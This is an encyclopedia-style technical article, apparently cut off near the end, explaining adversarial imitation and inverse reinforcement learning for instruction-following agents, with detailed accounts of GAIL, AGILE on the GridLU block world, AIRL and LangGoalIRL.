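# Adversarial discriminator training of instruction-conditioned reward models

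## Learning a reward by telling expert behaviour from the agent's

Adversarial discriminator training of instruction-conditioned reward models teaches an agent to follow instructions when no one has written code to check whether it succeeded. It trains two neural networks together, a policy and a discriminator. The policy chooses the agent's actions based on its observations and the instruction. The discriminator learns to distinguish examples of an expert carrying out the instruction from the policy's own attempts. Its score supplies the policy's reward, which rises as the policy's attempts come to look more like the expert's. The discriminator continues to train on the newer attempts.

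*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced training a generator against a discriminator as a way to produce images. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this method to agents that imitate an expert at a single task. Two later papers added instructions. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) presented AGILE, a system that learns from examples of finished tasks, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) used navigation directions written by people.

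### Why instructions are hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. To test AGILE, Bahdanau and colleagues built a five-by-five grid world with a few blocks, each a circle, square or triangle in red, blue or green. The agent moves like a cursor, one cell at a time, and can pick up a block or put it down. One instruction is "put a red circle above a blue square".

A state is the full situation at one moment: where every block lies, where the agent is and whether it is carrying something. At each step the policy gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ to every action $a$, where $s$ is the state and $c$ the instruction. The agent takes one action, the grid changes, and a reward $r_t$ arrives. One attempt at an instruction is a rollout, and the sequence of states and actions that it leaves behind is a trajectory. In this grid the agent sees the whole state; in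 other environments it may see only the few cells in front of it, and the policy has to work from that partial view, the observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return,

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the AGILE experiments, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.91 if it comes on the tenth step and 0.75 if it comes on the thirtieth, so quick solutions beat slow ones.

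All of this assumes a source for the reward $r_t$. For the red circle and the blue square, a programmed reward, meaning hand-written code that checks the result, takes a few lines. The code finds each red circle, looks at the cell below it, and returns 1 if that cell holds a blue square. The programmer still has to decide whether a circle in the top right corner is "above" a square in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues counted only immediate neighbours, a choice they admit is arbitrary. Their small formal language of spatial relations has 990 instructions, and code that rewards all of them has to account for what every word contributes to every sentence, which amounts to a full interpreter of the language.

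Vaguer instructions make this worse. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" has many goal states, meaning states that satisfy the instruction. The L can lie anywhere, in any orientation, with irrelevant blue blocks scattered around it. For a related task in the same grid, arranging four blocks of one colour in a square, a single instruction has 14,364,000 goal states. The square can be in 16 places and 3 colours, the agent can be in 25 positions, and the four leftover blocks can be arranged in 5,985 ways over the remaining cells and come in 2 colours.

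A competent programmer could still write that check, as Bahdanau and colleagues concede, because code can read the grid's contents exactly. They worry about settings outside the grid, where instructions come in ordinary, ambiguous language and the reward code would have to solve language understanding before the agent could start learning any. Examples are easier to provide than rules, since most people can pick out a photograph of an L made of blocks but few could write the rule for recognising one.

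Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train the policy to copy the expert's actions, without a reward. But a small mistake takes the agent into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy, and the mistakes compound. Ho and Ermon judged that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) give a further reason to learn a reward rather than a policy for instructions. An agent told to "go to the fruit bowl" needs a different route in every house, so a policy that has learned routes may fail in a new one. A reward for the same instruction could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house. However, the agent must then practise in the new house, which time or safety may not allow.

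### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains a set of demonstrations. Without further constraints, far too many rewards qualify. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by turning the reward into a probability distribution over trajectories. Where actions have certain outcomes, the model is

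$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau') ,$$

with $R(\tau)$ the total reward along trajectory $\tau$. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The expert is therefore allowed to be imperfect, which suited Ziebart and colleagues, whose experts were Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Fitting the model means choosing the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The all-zero reward now does badly, because it spreads probability evenly over every possible trajectory and leaves little for the recorded ones. Some ambiguity survives: adding the same constant to every step changes nothing when all trajectories have the same length.

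Everything that follows builds on the comparison in the fitting rule. At each update, the rule raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the best policy under the current reward, and lowers it for whatever that policy does more often than the expert. Applied literally, the rule takes a lot of computation, because finding the best policy means solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem at every update. Fu and colleagues avoided this by computing the answer exactly, in simulated houses whose full layout was available to their program. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Finn and colleagues found another solution in 2016 by recasting the maximum-entropy problem as a contest between a generator and a discriminator of a particular form, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) grew out of that work.

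### GAIL's two players

Ho and Ermon questioned the need to recover the expert's reward when the goal is only a policy that behaves like the expert. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning finds a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and no two policies have the same one.

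So one could try to match it directly. With a finite set of demonstrations, though, an exact match is a bad target. In a large environment most pairs never appear in the recordings, and the policy would have to avoid all of them merely because the data ran out. GAIL replaces the exact match with the verdict of a classifier, a neural network that can generalise from the pairs it has seen to similar ones. Write $D(s,a)$ for the discriminator's score, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the pair looks like the expert's. The objective is

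$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi) .$$

The discriminator raises the expression by scoring expert pairs near 1 and the policy's pairs near 0. The policy lowers it by producing pairs that the discriminator scores highly. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours variety. The entropy term mattered little in practice, since Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all but one of their nine control tasks.

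Training alternates. Each round starts with fresh rollouts from the current policy. The discriminator takes a gradient step to separate those rollouts from the expert's trajectories. Then the policy takes one reinforcement-learning step, with rewards from the updated discriminator, and the next round begins. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient directly, but here the environment stands in between, so the score has to serve as a reward. (Several formulas turn one into the other, and the choice has consequences of its own.)

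Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, without finishing one before updating the other. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that fully training the discriminator in every round would take too much computation and, on finite data, lead to overfitting. Ho and Ermon also limited how much the policy can change in one step, because noisy reward estimates could otherwise push it in the wrong direction. Adversarial imitation methods still have a reputation for instability, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the competition between the two networks.

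On a simulated humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every number of demonstrations Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never got beyond 60% of it. But on one simpler reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

From here on, as in most of the literature, a high score means "expert-like". Ho and Ermon's original GAIL paper uses the opposite convention, in which the discriminator outputs high values for the *agent's* behaviour and the policy minimises $\log D$ as a cost. Copying that formula without flipping the score gives a different reward. Bahdanau and colleagues made this mistake in an early version of their paper, where they argued against a "GAIL-style" reward of $\log D$. They later explained in an appendix that the faithful translation is $-\log(1-D)$.

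### What the score measures

Suppose the policy stands still for a moment and the discriminator learns perfectly. What score does it give? Leave actions aside and take one state $s$, the one with the red circle sitting directly above the blue square. Let $p_{\text{expert}}$ be the share of this state among the expert's recorded states and $p_{\text{policy}}$ its share among the policy's. The state contributes

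$$p_{\text{expert}} \log D + p_{\text{policy}} \log (1 - D)$$

to the discriminator's objective. A perfect discriminator can choose the score for each state separately, so it is enough to maximise this one expression. Its slope is $p_{\text{expert}}/D - p_{\text{policy}}/(1-D)$, which falls steadily as $D$ rises and reaches zero at

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{policy}}} .$$

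Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generated images, and the argument carries over unchanged.

If the finished arrangement makes up 30% of the expert's states and 10% of the policy's, then $D^* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. Among 1,000 states from each source, 300 copies come from the expert and 100 from the policy, so a copy drawn at random is the expert's three times in four. The expression above reaches its maximum of −0.225 at this score, compared with −0.262 at 0.9 and −0.277 at 0.5. The log-odds of the ideal score, $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. Chirra and colleagues base their account of adversarial imitation on that ratio.

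Once the policy has improved enough that the finished arrangement makes up 30% of its states too, the score of that state drops to 0.5. At 60%, it drops to 0.33. The circle is still above the square, as instructed, and the score falls only because the policy reaches that state more often.

A score of 0.5 from an ideal discriminator thus means that the state is equally common in the expert and policy data, not that there is a 50% chance the agent has carried out the instruction. For example, if the expert and the policy start from the same block layouts and their episodes last equally long, the opening state is equally common in both and scores 0.5, even though none of the task has been done. The 0.5 figure also depends on feeding the discriminator equal numbers of examples from each source. With two policy examples for every expert example, a state that is equally common in both would score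 one third.

A score of 0.5 everywhere does not prove that the policy matches the expert, because that conclusion requires a discriminator of unlimited capacity, and real ones are limited. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) analyses a simple discriminator for language-model answers whose inputs are eight measured properties of each answer, such as its length and a helpfulness rating. The optimal discriminator of this kind scores every answer 0.5 once the averages of those properties, of their squares and of their pairwise products are the same for expert and model. Two sets of answers could meet this condition and have almost no sentences in common. A discriminator that has learned too little will also give scores near 0.5.

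Keeping the discriminator as a permanent reward raises another problem. If adversarial training in its pure form ends with the policy matching the expert perfectly, the score is 0.5 on everything they do, so it no longer favours any of those states over another. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) therefore warns that a converged discriminator cannot train a new policy from scratch. On states that neither visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates. A new policy will spend much of its time in such states at first.

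### Putting the instruction into both networks

GAIL as Ho and Ermon built it learns one task per pair of networks. To cover many tasks, the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ and the discriminator becomes $D(s, a, c)$, with $c$ the instruction. The objective keeps its shape. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it out in this form, with observations in place of states. The ideal score becomes a comparison within one instruction:

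$$D^*(s,c) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(s \mid c)}{p_{\text{expert}}(s \mid c) + p_{\text{policy}}(s \mid c)} .$$

In the earlier example, a red circle above a blue square appears in 30% of expert states and 10% of policy states, so it scores 0.75. Under a second instruction, "put a blue square above a red circle", this arrangement is upside down. The expert never leaves the blocks like that, but a poorly trained policy still does so 10% of the time, so the score is 0. A discriminator without access to the instruction would have to pool the two cases. If the instructions are equally common, the arrangement appears in 15% of expert states and 10% of policy states. The discriminator then gives it 0.6, which rewards the agent for putting the red circle on top whichever instruction it was given.

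This only works if each instruction is equally common in the expert examples and the policy's rollouts. Suppose the first instruction accounts for 20% of the expert examples but 5% of the rollouts. A state that the expert and policy reach equally often under that instruction would then score 0.8 instead of 0.5, only because the instruction is more common in the expert examples.

Conditioning the discriminator on the instruction lets it share knowledge between tasks. It can use what it learns about "red" from one instruction in every other instruction that contains the word, so a single pair of networks can cover the 990 instructions of the grid, and perhaps some that were not in training. Zhou and Small tried a harder case, directions averaging 29 words for walking through photographed buildings, where the possible instructions cannot all be listed in advance.

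Early in training, however, the discriminator may not need to use the instruction. A new policy moves almost at random and rarely assembles anything, so "some blocks are neatly arranged" may be enough to separate the expert's states from the policy's. The discriminator needs to use colour, shape and order once the policy starts producing tidy arrangements that are wrong. Even then, it learns whatever sets the expert apart, which can include habits irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues point out that training it to score the expert high and the agent low is not the same as training it to reward the wanted behaviour. If the expert always happened to finish with the cursor in the left-hand column, the discriminator could come to require that too.

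## AGILE: rewards learned from examples of finished tasks

In AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), an expert supplies instructions, each paired with an image of the grid after the instruction has been carried out. For example, "put a red circle above a blue square" comes with an image in which a red circle sits directly above a blue square. The pair doesn't show the steps that led to the result, whereas GAIL needs whole expert trajectories with every state and action.

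Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues presented the idea at a workshop in May 2018, in *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. A longer version, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, came out the same year, and the final paper appeared in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The reward model learns what an instruction requires (the "what" in the workshop title), and the policy learns how to bring it about (the "how"). Like Fu and colleagues, Bahdanau and colleagues expected the reward model's knowledge to carry over to new situations better than the policy's.

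AGILE's examples are goal states, which contain no behaviour for a reward to explain, so its reward model has to learn adversarially, by contrasting them with the states the agent visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) points out that full demonstrations allow standard inverse reinforcement learning, as in Fu and colleagues' work in simulated houses.

### Training the two networks together

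The expert's pairs form a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The agent's own states go into a replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$, which holds up to 100,000 pairs and drops old ones as new ones arrive. Each state in the buffer carries the instruction that the agent was following at the time. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss of the discriminator $D(c,s)$,

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1-D(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(c,g)\big] ,$$

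where $g$ is a goal state from the expert. Confident mistakes cost the most. An expert's goal state adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9, and 1.61 if it scores 0.2. One of the agent's states adds 2.30 if it scores 0.9, and only 0.22 if it scores 0.2. Apart from the sign, this is the discriminator's half of the GAIL objective.

The loss treats every state in the buffer as a failure, but as the agent improves, more of those states show completed tasks. AGILE therefore discards the agent's highest-scoring states before each update and keeps only a fraction $\rho$, called the anticipated negative rate. A rate of 25% worked best.

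The policy's reward at step $t$ is

$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(c,s_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Everything else about the policy's training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Bahdanau and colleagues used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which many copies of the agent practise in parallel and pool their updates, but any algorithm that learns from rewards would do. The reward arrives at every step that the agent spends in a state that passes the threshold, and an episode runs on after the task is done. In a 30-step episode, an agent that finishes on the tenth step and then leaves the blocks alone collects a discounted total of about 17.4. One that finishes on the twentieth step collects about 8.6. (Training multiplied all of these rewards by 0.1, which leaves the comparison unchanged.)

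Sixteen workers share the job. One of them trains the discriminator, repeating these steps:

1. Draw an instruction and a starting layout, and let the current policy act for 15 steps.
2. Add the resulting states to the buffer, each with the instruction.
3. Draw 128 pairs from the expert's dataset.
4. Draw a larger batch from the buffer, score it, and throw out the highest scores until 128 pairs remain.
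5. Take one gradient step on the loss over these 256 pairs, then shrink any weights that have grown too large, a precaution that Bahdanau and colleagues found crucial.
6. Share the new weights with the other workers and carry on with the episode, starting a new one after 30 steps.

The other fifteen workers train the policy. They also act for 15 steps at a time, but then score each state with the latest discriminator, turn the scores into zeros and ones, and update the policy. Letting all the workers write to the buffer made no difference to performance, so the discriminator's worker can supply all the negative examples itself.

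The published pseudocode for the fourth step seems to contain an error that would affect reproductions. It draws $BS/(2(1-\rho))$ pairs, where $BS$ is the full batch of 256. At $\rho = 25\%$, that is about 171 pairs, of which only 43 would survive. Ending up with 128 pairs requires drawing 512, so the intended expression is probably $BS/(2\rho)$.

### Departures from GAIL

Apart from the instruction, the main change is that AGILE's discriminator has no access to actions, whereas Ho and Ermon trained theirs on pairs of states and actions. The expert and agent therefore need not move in the same way. For example, a person could build the arrangement by hand for an agent that moves like a cursor. Methods that learn from full demonstrations usually assume that the expert and agent share the same set of movements.

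Using only finished states also changes what the score measures. When the expert and agent data both contain whole trajectories, an ideal discriminator gives an opening layout a score of 0.5. AGILE's expert data contain no opening layouts except those that already satisfy the instruction, so an ideal discriminator gives an ordinary opening layout a score of 0. The states therefore fall into two groups, finished and unfinished, which suits a yes-or-no reward. GAIL instead uses the logarithm of the score, and there has been some disagreement over which to use. A yes-or-no reward gives the agent no credit for progress. Once the discriminator is accurate, a red circle earns zero whether it is one cell from its place or in the far corner.

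AGILE's negative examples are also older than GAIL's. GAIL uses fresh rollouts, while AGILE's buffer holds the equivalent of more than 3,000 full episodes, so its discriminator keeps training on mistakes that the current policy may no longer make.

### Two ways to read an instruction

Both networks receive the grid, including the surrounding wall, as a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels, with 8 by 8 pixels for each cell. Bahdanau and colleagues tried two designs for feeding in the instruction.

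The main discriminator design builds its network from the structure of the instruction. GridLU's instructions come from a formal grammar and look like NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE))). A neural module network has one small module for each word and connects the modules according to how the brackets are nested. Convolutional layers first turn the image into a 5-by-5 map with 64 numbers per cell. In one branch, the "circle" module processes this map and passes its output to "red"; in the other, "square" processes the map and passes its output to "blue". The "NorthFrom" module combines the two branches. The discriminator then takes the largest value of each of the 64 features across the map, and a small final network turns those values into a score. Taking the largest values means the score depends little on where the two blocks are on the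 grid.

Twelve modules cover all 990 instructions: three colours, three shapes, five relations and one for the agent itself. They share a single set of convolution weights $W$. The module for word $x$ computes

$$m_x(h_l,h_r) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+\gamma_x)\odot(W * [h_l;h_r]) + \beta_x\big) ,$$

where $h_l$ and $h_r$ are the maps coming from the branches below, $*$ is the convolution, $\odot$ is multiplication feature by feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A word with one argument, such as "red", gets zeros in place of $h_r$. The only parts that belong to the word are $\gamma_x$ and $\beta_x$, a multiplier and an offset for each feature. Learning "red" means learning two short lists of numbers. The convolution covers three cells by three, a cell and its immediate neighbours, which happens to be the range over which GridLU defines its relations.

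The policy has the same design but its own weights. An extra layer reintroduces the original grid map before the policy chooses an action, presumably because a route depends on more than the blocks named in the instruction.

This design is given the sentence structure, which ordinary English would not provide. The second design reads the instruction as a plain sequence of tokens. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, produces 100 numbers for the whole sentence. Those numbers set the multipliers and offsets in a five-layer convolutional network. Nothing in this design marks which colour goes with which shape, so the model also has to learn that during training.

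### Spatial relations in GridLU

GridLU, short for Grid Language Understanding, is named after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's blocks-world program of the early 1970s. The agent can walk over blocks unless it is carrying one. Its colour changes when it picks something up, so a single image shows the full state.

The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions, which describe blocks in 15 ways: three by colour, three by shape and nine by both. In 150 of the instructions, the agent itself has to end up in some relation to a block. These combine five relations (four directions and "same location"), 15 descriptions and two orders of mention. The other 840 relate two blocks, combining four directions with 15 descriptions for one block and 14 for the other. Each episode puts the named blocks, one irrelevant block and the agent in random cells and allows 30 steps. It succeeds if its last state satisfies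 the instruction.

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a programmed reward for this task to score the agents and train a baseline, but AGILE's policy never received it. After 500 million training steps, AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the programmed reward. A version of AGILE that read the instruction as plain tokens reached 97.5%, so parsing the instruction helped a little but was not essential. The reward model's yes-or-no outputs matched the programmed reward up to 99.5% of the time. The model learned from examples alone that "above" in this task means directly above.

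Bahdanau and colleagues held a tenth of the 990 instructions out of training to check whether the agent was learning each one as a separate task. The agent did as well on those as on the ones it had practised. This is good evidence that the networks build up the meaning of a sentence from its words, but the test is easier than it sounds, because every instruction has an equivalent with exactly the same goal states. For example, the grammar generates one instruction for a red circle north of a blue square and another for a blue square south of a red circle. If the held-out tenth was a random draw, about nine in ten of its instructions described a goal the agent had already practised under different wording.

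### Arrangements without a programmed reward

On GridLU-Relations, AGILE can match an existing hand-written reward function, but a learned reward is not needed there. The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to the intended use because Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for it. Each instruction names one of nine arrangements of four blocks, such as "circle", "snake" or "disconnected", either alone or with one of three colours. This makes 36 instructions, with about 390 million goal states in total.

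A program generated the expert's examples by randomly shifting, rotating, reflecting or recolouring each arrangement. AGILE trained on 100,000 of them, roughly one in every 3,900 possible goal states. In a practical application, people would have to supply or label the images. The program also drew its examples from the same distribution that the agent met in its episodes, which real photographs would probably match less closely.

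Half of the episodes began with four blocks of one colour. The other half began with eight blocks, four in each of two colours, and the instruction specified which colour to use. Bahdanau and colleagues judged the final states of 200 test episodes by eye and found that the agent had made the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks and 24% of those with eight.

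With eight blocks, the agent usually started on the correct arrangement, ran into blocks of the other colour and could not recover. This is plausible because eight blocks fill almost a third of the grid and an agent carrying one cannot move through the others, so it may have to clear a path before it can build. The agent was apparently aiming at the right shape, which suggests that the policy was the weak part. The 24% result does not prove this, because there was no programmed reward to compare against and so no automatic measure of how often the reward model was wrong on crowded grids.

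The missing reward also affected how Bahdanau and colleagues picked the agent to test. They trained ten copies for each type of episode and chose the one that best fooled its discriminator. The 58% therefore describes a selected run, and they selected it using the same learned reward they were testing. A policy would look good by this measure if its discriminator were easy to fool. Someone using AGILE on a real task would face the same difficulty, and would probably want people to judge a sample of episodes from every run before choosing.

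### Changing the rules and freezing the reward model

If the reward model has learned what instructions mean, it should remain valid when the physics of the grid changes. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by training AGILE as usual and then making every red square immovable. An agent told to put a red square above a blue circle could no longer move the square, so it had to fetch the circle and leave it in the cell below the square.

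Success on instructions that refer to a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Bahdanau and colleagues then froze the reward model and kept training the policy under the new rules, using only the frozen model's rewards. Success rose to 69.3% without any new expert examples.

That is a little over a third of what was lost. The policy may have done better than this suggests, because some episodes look impossible. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the instructions as still achievable in almost all cases, but blocks start in random cells, and a red square that starts in the bottom row can never have a blue circle beneath it. That happens one time in five, and every instruction that fixes a direction from the red square has the same problem at one of the walls. For such instructions, the highest possible success rate may be nearer 80% than 100%. Training an agent on the programmed reward under the new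 rules would have shown how much of the remaining gap was due to the reward model.

The test was also easy for the frozen reward model because the policy already knew how to do most of the task, so it mostly visited states much like those the discriminator had trained on. A policy starting from scratch would visit many others. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards that work for the policy trained alongside them can fail to train a new one. How badly they fail depends on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories it learned from. Their rewards came from human preferences between behaviours, so the result doesn't transfer directly to AGILE, but AGILE's reward model also learned alongside one policy.

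Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the original one had. A frozen reward may be useful for only a limited amount of training, since a policy that trains long enough can find its errors and nothing corrects them any more.

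*DrS* (2024), a study of learned rewards for robot manipulation, supports reusing them for the same reason as Bahdanau and colleagues: when the dynamics change, a learned reward can train a new policy suited to them. It adds that fine-tuning the old policy on a sparse reward is sometimes less efficient. AGILE's frozen reward is sparse because it rewards only finished states, and this could be another reason why the recovery stopped at 69.3%. None of these studies used AGILE's own reward model. Whether that model could train a new policy from scratch is still an open question, and this would be a harder test of the claim that it has learned what the instructions mean.

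### Cameras, bodies and ordinary language

All of these results come from a small grid that the agent sees in full from above, and the expert's images show the same view. Bahdanau and colleagues name two problems that a first-person agent in a three-dimensional world would add. The expert's images and the agent's observations would come from different viewpoints, so the discriminator could tell them apart by the camera angle and ignore the task. The agent's arms or body might also appear in its own images but never in the expert's, and the discriminator could use that difference just as easily. The researchers suggested borrowing methods from third-person imitation, which train networks to disregard such differences, but did not try them.

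*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) applied instruction-conditioned discriminators to real robots. It started from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One discriminator learned to separate the expert's movements from the model's, given the same image and instruction. A second learned from mismatches, such as an expert's movement paired with the wrong instruction. The reward combined both discriminators' scores, and the robot gathered no new experience during training.

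The gains were largest in simulated tests that changed the task itself. On one of the four groups of tasks, the success rate rose from 17% for the model trained by behavioural cloning to 46%. A version without the mismatched instructions reached 29%, so a good part of the improvement came from training the reward model to detect movements that don't match the instruction. On a physical robot, Kondoh and colleagues' method beat the cloned model on all four household tasks, for example by 85% to 60% at putting dishes in a rack, though with only ten trials per task. This makes it much more plausible that the general design works with cameras and real objects. It is little evidence about AGILE's choice to score finished states, because these discriminators score short stretches of movement.

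The experiments also leave natural language untested, because every instruction in GridLU came from a grammar. Bahdanau and colleagues took the plain-token network's 97.5% score as a sign that AGILE could work with natural language. The result does show that the network can manage without a parse, but the network read the same few words each time, in a fixed order and with one meaning each. People describing the same grid would write "stick the red one on top of the blue square", leave out whatever seemed obvious, and use words that never appear in the expert's examples.

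## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with human-written instructions

Zhou and Small trained their system, LangGoalIRL, on instructions written by people rather than generated from a grammar. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at routes through photographed buildings and wrote directions that a robot could follow. Three workers described the same route differently. One told the robot to stop beside a purple wall, another at an entrance with window panes, and the third in a doorway to the right of the television.

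LangGoalIRL appeared in 2020 and at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. Like GAIL, it learns from whole expert trajectories. Its discriminator comes from AIRL, and it adds a third network that generates an instruction from a trajectory. Most of its advantage over simpler methods comes from that third network.

### A discriminator with a reward inside it

GAIL's discriminator can be any classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave AIRL's discriminator a fixed form:

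$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)} .$$

The probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the current policy gives to the action is already available, so the program fills it in and training adjusts only $f$.

Suppose the expert turns right in a hallway 80% of the time and the policy 20% of the time, and both reach the hallway equally often. The ideal score for a right turn is $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$, which requires $\exp f = 0.8$, or $f \approx -0.22$. Once the policy also turns right 80% of the time, the ideal score falls to 0.5, as it would in GAIL. But $f$ stays at −0.22, because the drop comes entirely from the change in $\pi$. A left turn has $f = \log 0.2 \approx -1.61$, so $f$ still ranks the right turn higher even though both turns now have an ideal score of 0.5.

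Fu, Luo and Levine proved that the ideal $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action, and that this equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the state's overall value. The log-odds of the score work out as

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) ,$$

and AIRL uses this as the policy's reward. The last term is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it encourages variety. An earlier version of the idea, by Finn and colleagues, scored entire trajectories. When Fu, Luo and Levine implemented it, the estimates were so noisy that the policy learned very poorly, which is why AIRL scores single steps.

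An advantage makes a poor description of a task, though. Turning right has a high advantage in this hallway only because the kitchen happens to lie that way. To separate what the expert wants from the layout of the building, AIRL splits $f$ in two:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The function $g$ is the reward, and the $h$ terms are called shaping. Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. Added up along a trajectory with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs:

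$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T} h(s_{T+1}) - h(s_1) .$$

The policy does not control where it starts, and the other term shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer, so we cannot tell from demonstrations alone how much of $f$ is reward and how much is shaping. A separate shaping network can absorb the part of $f$ that depends on the layout, which leaves $g$ closer to the task. Fu, Luo and Levine's guarantee that $g$ will carry over to an environment with different dynamics holds only if $g$ does not depend on actions. Zhou and Small's $g$ does depend on them, as does the $g$ in *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a later extension of the method.

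### Attending to the words that matter now

To handle instructions, Zhou and Small give both parts of $f$ the instruction $c$ as an extra input:

$$g(s,a,c) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([e^s;\, \mathrm{Att}(s,c);\, e^a]\big), \qquad h(s,c) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([e^s;\, \mathrm{Att}(s,c)]\big) .$$

Here $e^s$ and $e^a$ are lists of numbers that represent the state and the action, the brackets join lists end to end, and an MLP is a plain feedforward network. $\mathrm{Att}(s,c)$ condenses the instruction into a single list, and does so differently in each state. It compares the state with every word, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the words' representations with those weights. If "hallway", "bedroom" and "bed" had match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A few steps later, with the hallway behind the agent, "bed" might carry most of the weight.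 (The main text of the paper computes the weights as plain ratios of the match scores, which could come out negative. The appendix has the usual softmax, which gives the figures above.)

At each viewpoint, the agent sees 36 photographs, covering 12 directions at 3 angles of elevation, and then either moves to one of up to 13 neighbouring viewpoints or stops. Because it never sees the building from above, its state has to include what it saw earlier, which an LSTM compresses into a single vector. Zhou and Small first trained this LSTM by copying the expert's actions, then froze it and used it in every method they compared. Even their version of AGILE, which is designed to work without expert actions, therefore benefited from them indirectly.

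### Reusing old experience

LangGoalIRL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from old experience as well as fresh rollouts. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a state under an instruction, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates. Soft actor-critic is usually used for continuous actions, but this task has at most 14 discrete ones, so Zhou and Small adapted the algorithm to average over all of them exactly.

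The replay buffer stores steps without their rewards. Each time the policy trains on a batch of 100 old steps, the current $g$ scores them again, so the rewards are never outdated. Zhou and Small use $g$ alone as the reward, without the shaping terms or the $-\log \pi$ term. Soft actor-critic already adds an entropy bonus, so including $-\log \pi$ would count it twice.

As in AGILE, the buffer also supplies the discriminator's negative examples. The buffer holds a million steps, as many as a whole training run produces, so it never drops any. Using old negatives departs from AIRL's theory, in which the negatives come from the policy whose probabilities appear in the formula for $D$. Zhou and Small accept this mismatch to get more use out of each step.

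### A network that writes instructions

With only these parts, LangGoalIRL did little better than behavioural cloning. The discriminator had too few instructions to learn from and generalised badly to new ones. To fix this, Zhou and Small added a goal generator, a network that takes a trajectory and writes an instruction that would fit it.

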